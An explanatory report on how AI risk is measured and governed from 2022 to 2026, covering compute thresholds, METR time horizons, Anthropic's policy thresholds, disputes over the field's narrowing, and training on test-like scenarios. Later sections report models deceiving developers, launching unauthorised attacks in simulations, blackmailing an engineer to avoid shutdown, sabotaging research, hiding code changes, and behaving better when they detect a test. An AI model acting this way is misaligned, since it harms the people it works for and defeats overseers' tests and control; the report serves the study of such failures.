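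The strongest argument for the change is that the old thresholds gave the people judging the evidence a reason to find that a model hadn't crossed one, since declaring that it had could oblige Anthropic to pay for very costly safeguards or to stop. Campbell's example of police officers who left crimes unrecorded is similar. A company that can report a high risk without stopping has less reason to understate it. But if it can continue regardless of what it reports, readers have to supply the pressure that the threshold was meant to provide.

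### Counting operations

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

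For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

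Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just over. The table compares this example with two real models from 2024.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Over the EU line? | Over California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
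| Example | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no |

DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. It beat Meta's model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the training compute. A count of operations does not measure this efficiency, which keeps improving. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two years later using an eighth of the compute. Spending on the largest models has meanwhile grown, so a fixed threshold covers more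 and more of them while missing smaller models that have the capabilities that first alarmed lawmakers.

Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. A model can give much better answers without more training if it spends longer reasoning about each question, and a small model can learn from a large one's outputs. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a model used to write birthday cards and one used to run a power station. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable for fixed thresholds.

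Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can also estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, much as SALT negotiators could count launchers using satellites. A compute threshold also spares small companies. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about seven million chip-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips, and cost about $14 million, which few university laboratories or new companies could afford.

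Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who made the fullest case for compute thresholds in 2024, recommended them only as a first filter for choosing which models to study more closely. The EU's threshold works largely this way. A developer can argue that a model above it is not dangerous, and the Commission can add a model below it or change the number. The threshold resembles the death rate in the 1848 Public Health Act, which only allowed an inquiry to begin. The filter therefore fails worst when a capable model falls below the threshold, because its developer has no automatic duty to check whether it is dangerous.

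### The EU's list of risks and the safety institutes

The AI Act's preamble mentions many systemic risks, including major accidents, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, loss of privacy and help with weapons. The Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how developers could meet their duties. The list of risks that every signatory has to assess became shorter over the code's four versions, between November 2024 and July 2025.

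| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | named | compulsory |
| Cyberattacks | named | compulsory |
| Loss of control over a model | named | compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation of people on a large scale | named | compulsory |
| Automated AI research | named | a capability to consider, not a separate risk |
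| Discrimination on a large scale | named | only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |

By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks for "potential consideration". Civil society groups objected that this made fundamental rights optional. The final text partly addressed this by requiring signatories to follow a process for identifying further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But each developer decides which further risks it identifies, while the four named risks apply to every signatory. One argument for a short list was that other European laws already covered discrimination, but hardly any covered models that help make a virus. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

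Anthropic also changed its list in version 3.0, adding the risk that a model might sabotage the company developing it and removing radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason, and suggest that it may no longer have expected the removed risks to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says in the policy that it deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on social effects.

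Government bodies went through a similar change in 2025. Britain had set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and its early plans included work on bias and misinformation. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also continued to study how people might lose control of AI.

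In June 2025 the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's new tasks included testing for "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, looking for hidden flaws in foreign models, and opposing burdensome foreign rules. Measurability alone cannot explain these changes, since researchers had been measuring bias in software for years. Both governments had new political priorities, and weapons and hacking were the parts of AI safety that fitted them best.

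### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of general ability comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the **time horizon**, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, however long the model needs. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve, which one can write as

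chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
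| Best model in March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Best public models in November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new and harder tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Anthropic once used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a marker of autonomy, and the best public models are now well beyond that range.

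A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. Its specialists start without knowing the background, as a new employee would, so they take longer than somebody familiar with the work. Even on these tasks, success depends on more than length. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

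Longer horizons also take more work to measure. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to *METR's February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Timing three people on each of 50 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail. Much research also has no answer that a computer can check.

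Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on such tasks, but people have to judge the results, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

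Statisticians have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the date when models reached a given horizon by only about four months. It would matter more to a regulator who had written a fixed number of hours into law.

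The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. This is mainly evidence against extending the chart to ordinary research, which METR had warned against, and does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

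### The threshold for automated research

The remaining threshold in Anthropic's policy is the hardest to measure. It covers AI that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". This is a clear case of narrowing, but the company also has a substantive reason for the choice, because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

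Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress. Its example assumes that developers normally gain a factor of three each year from more computing power and another factor of three from better methods, for a combined factor of nine. At double the pace, they would make two years' gains in one year, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, because doubling the effort may not double the progress.

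Anthropic has revised this definition twice since version 3.0, in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change specified that AI does not meet the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady, AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but the threshold has not been met. An earlier version also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached this lower threshold. Version 3.0 removed it and kept only the higher one.

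In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic allowed METR to investigate the acceleration of AI R&D at the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.

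That same week, Anthropic stated in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already met it. A range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below the threshold of 2, so the company and its critics could accept the same measurement and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

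Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get outside experts to review any Risk Report from which it has removed important evidence. If it also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was under control. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects very fast progress of this kind to end badly, says companies could simply stop, and rejects the idea that they have no choice.

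At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. Pausing releases does not directly slow this self-improvement. By August, Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of a model more capable than any the company had released, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

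## The dispute over whether AI safety has narrowed, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, critics inside and outside AI safety have complained that the field has become too narrow, but they disagree about what it has left out. Some say it avoids the hardest part of **alignment**, getting a very capable AI to pursue the goals people intend. Others say it studies models but neglects the companies and institutions that use them, or that it talks as if human extinction were the only danger. People often combine these complaints, although they partly conflict. The field is unlikely to be both preoccupied with superintelligence and unwilling to think about it, unless its public statements differ from its daily research.

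### Looking where the light is

In July 2022 Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, reviewed other researchers' plans and argued that nearly all of them missed the central difficulty. He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour would. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, took this complaint as given and tried to explain it. He compared the field to a drunk who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

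His explanation is mainly about selection. An imaginary newcomer, Alice, works on getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. For example, a thief might steal a diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the security camera. An AI might know that the diamond was gone, but people who trained it by checking the camera would have rewarded it for saying the diamond was safe. After a few months, Alice correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work helps humanity survive. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

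Wentworth adds that a company head who wants to build AI quickly will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety allows it. He also thinks researchers notice that a model could tamper with the sensors people use to check it, see no way to begin, and find a reason to return to an easier problem. He blames this on recruitment through effective altruism's student clubs, and wants people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist to form a mostly separate community.

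The selection argument is plausible and does not assume that anyone is foolish or dishonest, but Wentworth grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His argument about flinching is weaker, because he treats any reason a researcher gives as a rationalisation, so no answer could count against it. Researchers would have better evidence against him if a method they had developed on easy problems still worked when a model interfered with the checks on it.

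One later reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, replied that much of this "streetlighting" was researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. If he is right, the pattern Wentworth described is common to many fields, though the usual standard of work may not be good enough for AI safety.

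### Models and the organisations around them

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to how the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, defined safety. The report's definition was mostly about whether an AI system avoids harmful outputs. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between machines, operators, managers and rules. A model is only one part of such a system. Testing it can show that it is reliable, but Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety:

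- An accurate face-recognition program can work perfectly and help somebody persecute a minority.
- Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aircraft fly safely because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes.

So nobody can call a model safe without knowing who will use it and how. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that simpler systems would often be better where lives are at stake.

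*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar argument with past disasters. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a program tells two kinds of case apart.) Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, but NASA did not act on the warning. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the airliner differed in important ways, the company did not tell pilots, and fatal crashes followed. In both cases, better tests of the part would have helped only if somebody had been willing to delay a launch over the results. Kroll and colleagues think technical fixes remain popular partly because they are easier to score.

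Their best example of good practice also uses a number. Large internet companies often give a service an "error budget", the amount of time it may be unavailable. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. After that, the engineers can hold back new features. This works because managers have accepted the limit in advance and must explain any decision to override it. A measured target can therefore be part of how an organisation maintains safety. Documents and audits can also become empty rituals, just as easily as benchmarks can.

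If a model's test scores predicted the harm it caused in very different organisations, that would count against Dobbe and Kroll, but nobody has yet shown that they do. A stronger objection is that system safety usually deals with parts that do not try to defeat the controls around them. If a model can deceive its overseers, even a well-run company needs to know what is happening inside the model. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about hypothetical future AI as a distraction, so they do not answer this objection.

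### The focus on extinction

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that public discussion of AI safety has concentrated on existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. They warn that this focus may make researchers who care about safety for other reasons feel excluded, give the public a false idea of the field, and lead people who doubt predictions of such a catastrophe to oppose safety measures in general.

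They then checked the published research and found no such concentration. They searched two academic databases, followed the references of 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of 2,783 papers. The most common subject was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on superintelligence.

This is good evidence that safety research was broader than its reputation, but the method made that result more likely. The search terms included "robust", which was bound to bring in work on noisy data by people who may never have considered themselves safety researchers. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where people discuss extinction most.

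The focus on catastrophe is clearer in company policy. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) notes that most developers' safety frameworks have no threshold for racial or other discrimination. NVIDIA's framework is an exception and sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review. Cohere covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

### What benchmarks select

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) explains how a field could narrow without anyone deciding that it should. The position paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and its twelve authors include Koyejo and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. They accept that benchmarks brought great progress. Their concern is **exaptation**, the biological term for when a trait that evolved for one purpose later becomes important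 for another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if someone preserves them in the meantime.

Benchmarks affect who stays in the field. When progress means small gains on shared tasks, people with more chips and engineers have a direct advantage, and others stop trying to compete. The NeurIPS conference began with neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and physicists alongside computer scientists, but most researchers from outside computer science now play only a small part in it. Lotfi and colleagues think the field loses useful combinations of ideas as a result. For example, attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, came from work on machine translation, whose researchers had kept their own conferences and standards. It later helped AlphaFold2 predict the shapes of proteins.

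*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds that the rewards for high scores increasingly go to well-funded companies, which can also influence the tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and the arrangement stayed secret until the company announced its o3 model and advertised the model's FrontierMath results.

Benchmarks also affect which problems researchers choose and, as Koch and Peterson argued, favour methods that already work. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but older statistical methods kept outperforming them until the mid-2010s. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks delayed the neural approach, though they admit that benchmarks eventually confirmed it.

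Finally, a score cannot reflect uses that nobody has thought of. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. AI researchers could not have set a benchmark for it because nobody knew the field would need it.

Lotfi and colleagues think this matters more for safety because safety research lacks an agreed **ground truth**, the correct answer used to mark a test result. A photograph either contains a bird or does not, and the rules of Go are fixed before a game begins. But people have to work out together what "aligned" or "interpretable" should mean, and they still disagree, as they do about fairness. Researchers also have decades of evidence that better capability scores go with real progress, but no comparable evidence for safety scores. If they compete on refusal rates anyway, they may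 settle on the first measure that becomes popular and stop looking for a better one.

The distinction is useful but too sharp. Translation has no single right answer either, and benchmarks worked well there. Whether a model would help somebody make a virus is a fact about the world, even though it is hard to observe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the difficulty better, I think, as one of proving a negative. A capability researcher has to show that a model can do something, while a safety researcher has to show that it will not do something, even under pressure. If a model gives no dangerous answer in n independent tests, the most one can say with 95% confidence is that

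failure rate < about 3 ÷ n

A thousand tests with no dangerous answers therefore show only that the rate of such answers is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a product that received a million similar requests a day could still give 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tests and that the model does not behave better when it detects a test. These problems would remain even if everyone agreed on what counts as dangerous.

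Another weakness of the paper's history is that its examples are all ideas that eventually succeeded. It does not show how many neglected ideas deserved neglect. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the discoveries a field failed to make, and compare their case to protecting species before anyone knows which will prove useful. They also acknowledge that the cost of computing and the dominance of large companies have helped narrow AI research.

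Their remedies are fairly modest. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results, and accept the best from each list. It could draw lots among papers of nearly equal merit. Funders could support unproven ideas for a limited time and then check the results. These remedies would be worth trying even if the historical argument is only partly right, since the likely downside is some wasted grants and conference places.

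### What the counts show

Several teams have counted safety papers, and their totals differ largely because they define safety differently. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and put ordinary reliability research in a separate category. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, searched for keywords. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, and included safety work on products already in use.

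| Count | What counts as safety | Safety papers | Share of papers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| *Brainrot*, 2025 | Papers with safety keywords | over 2,000 | about 12% |
| Strauss and colleagues, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 1,178 | about 12% |

The definition also changes the trend. By the keyword count, safety already made up about 9% of papers in 2022 and grew by about a third in three years. By Silva's count, it made up 1.5% in 2023 and more than quadrupled in two years.

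Silva also sorted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by subject. The table shows the three largest areas and some smaller ones that matter to the dispute.

| Area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
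| Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, combined | 28 | 1.3% |

These figures fit Wentworth's view, since little of this work is about the theory he favours. But the count leaves out forums, where theorists publish much of their work, and interpretability could still help with problems like Alice's.

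Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes forum posts. It estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's outputs through further training. The *Orthodox Problems* page on the review's website lists 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address an AI's incentive to resist correction. Counting agendas is a poor way to measure effort, though, because the site applies the word both to one team's project and to the "enormous, leaderless" practice of iterative alignment. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so they are likely to miss the kind of work that Wentworth complains is absent.

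There is no good count of whether work on the hardest problems has shrunk, because nobody has consistent records from both the earlier period and now. Suppose 10 of a field's 20 researchers worked on theory in 2015, and 50 of 1,500 do now. Theory's share would have fallen from half to about 3%, while the number of theorists would have grown fivefold. Wentworth could cite the fall in share, and his critics the rise in numbers.

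The evidence better supports the complaint that researchers study models in isolation. Silva found that 94% of safety papers used automated scores, about 1% studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a deployed system. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Strauss and colleagues found that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Outside researchers mostly cannot see the companies' records of how people use their products.

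Some of this gap comes from where researchers looked and how they classified the work. Machine learning conferences mainly publish experiments on models, and specialists in law or management publish elsewhere. Silva defined most research on social bias as ethics. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy, and estimates that this part of the field has grown about 30% a year.

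Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), used a language model to rate how far 3,536 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. A paper could receive that label just for never mentioning the other field, as most technical papers would, so the label does not imply hostility. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, while 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems.

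The 28 papers in the last row of the table show that few conference papers were directly about catastrophes. But many people work on interpretability or oversight because they fear a catastrophe, and a count of topics cannot measure their motives. The 28 papers therefore also do not settle whether the field has shrunk to existential risk.

Spending is even harder to trace. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up from under 1% to under 5% of staff at five large AI companies, but the companies do not publish their safety spending by area. Funders' calls for proposals show what research they asked for, which may differ from what they funded. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most of these areas involved experiments on current language models, but the list also included theory and new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

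### Theory, institutions and the case for tractable work

Theoretical work has continued, and some of it has substantial funding. Wentworth himself praised ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, as a place where people were making progress on hard problems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme on mathematical guarantees that AI systems will stay within specified limits. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million alignment fund and invited proposals from specialists in complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science.

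Other researchers have brought institutions back into the discussion of existential risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people could lose control of their future without any machine trying to seize power. This concern is systemic, and the people raising it take extinction seriously. Arb Research's review excludes policy, resilience and indirect risks, so a reader who relied on it could easily underestimate how much of this work exists.

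Britain has also funded research on how whole systems cope with AI. In October 2024 its safety institute offered about 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for "systemic" safety, covering problems such as deepfakes and failures in health care or energy supply. The first round was worth £4 million, much less than Open Philanthropy's call.

Defenders of tractable work say that it builds the field, and that some of the people it attracts may later take on harder problems. Silva's figures support the first claim, since the annual number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Nobody has checked how many of the newcomers move on to harder problems. Wentworth would expect few to do so, because the rewards that attracted them to tractable work would also give them reason to stay in it.

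Researchers also sometimes choose an easier problem because work on the harder one has gone badly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. In 2025 the team reported that the autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks, and it gave them a lower priority. Those results gave researchers a reason to adopt a narrower goal. In the approach that the Shallow Review's website calls *Pragmatic interpretability*, they use simpler tools and proxy tasks, and no longer seek a complete account of how a model works.

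MIRI's history is the best evidence that early, broader work struggled to show progress. In 2020 it said its main research programme of the previous three years had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders had done what Alice does in Wentworth's story, and for the same reason. Funders who want more people to keep working on the hardest problems will have to pay them for years without results, and will struggle to tell good work from bad during that time.

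## What measured targets have done to AI safety work, 2025 and 2026

Whether or not AI safety as a whole has narrowed, companies now use safety tests to decide when to release a model, and at least one has trained models on scenarios much like those in its tests. Some of the consequences are well documented, while others are inferred from a plausible argument and very little data.

### A cancelled release

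On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model also scored poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI was to hold its developer event the next day, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

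In August, OpenAI had already paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra, the previous model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model over its hacking ability. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying it stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks and its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also made alignment tests a condition of using GPT-6 Astra inside the company.

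OpenAI had set a launch month but cancelled the launch after its researchers found a problem, which is good evidence that test results can change an expensive decision. Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

However, OpenAI's staff still had to judge how much deception in the test results was too much. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Jackson's main objection is that a company with strong financial reasons to release a model should not be the one to decide. The cancellation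 shows that tests can stop a release when the developer is willing to act on them. Nobody can say what harm the cancellation prevented, since the public never used the model.

OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which appeared seven weeks later, has a section on one kind of deception. The delay was well justified if further training made the model more honest, but training can also remove only the behaviour that a test detects and leave other dishonest behaviour in place.

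### Training on scenarios like the test

Anthropic has studied this problem in its own models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. They measured how often the model gave in to temptations to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. The average across the three was 22%.

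The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not take the harmful action. This had surprisingly little effect. They then produced new transcripts by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open and to oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new replies, the model discussed why the harmful action was wrong, whereas earlier it had often just ignored the option.

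In their best training material, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice. This is nothing like the test, since the AI has no temptation to resist. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
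| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have nearly the same score, but they behaved differently in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues found that direct training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best in their overall category for misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the misbehaviour rate on the original test went back up to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers.

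Anthropic had already trained two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

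This is the best-demonstrated downside of a measured target in AI safety, although the evidence comes from one company's small and medium-sized models. The separate audits are themselves automated and cover a limited list of failures. The experiments also show how to use a test well. The researchers could recognise the better training material because it looked nothing like the test and because they had a second set of measurements. They still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as a particular trick for getting round a safeguard.

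In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an informed judgement and is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it suggests that the company has not solved the problem. Anthropic has also described four more kinds of failure in simulated workplaces, such as an agent altering records or hiding a change to code. It hopes that concrete cases will let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Each new case extends the tests to more of the original worry, but also gives developers another scenario they could train on too directly.

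### When a model recognises a test

A safety score is only useful if a model behaves in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. In Anthropic's 2025 study of blackmail, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

The effect on a score follows from simple arithmetic:

measured rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

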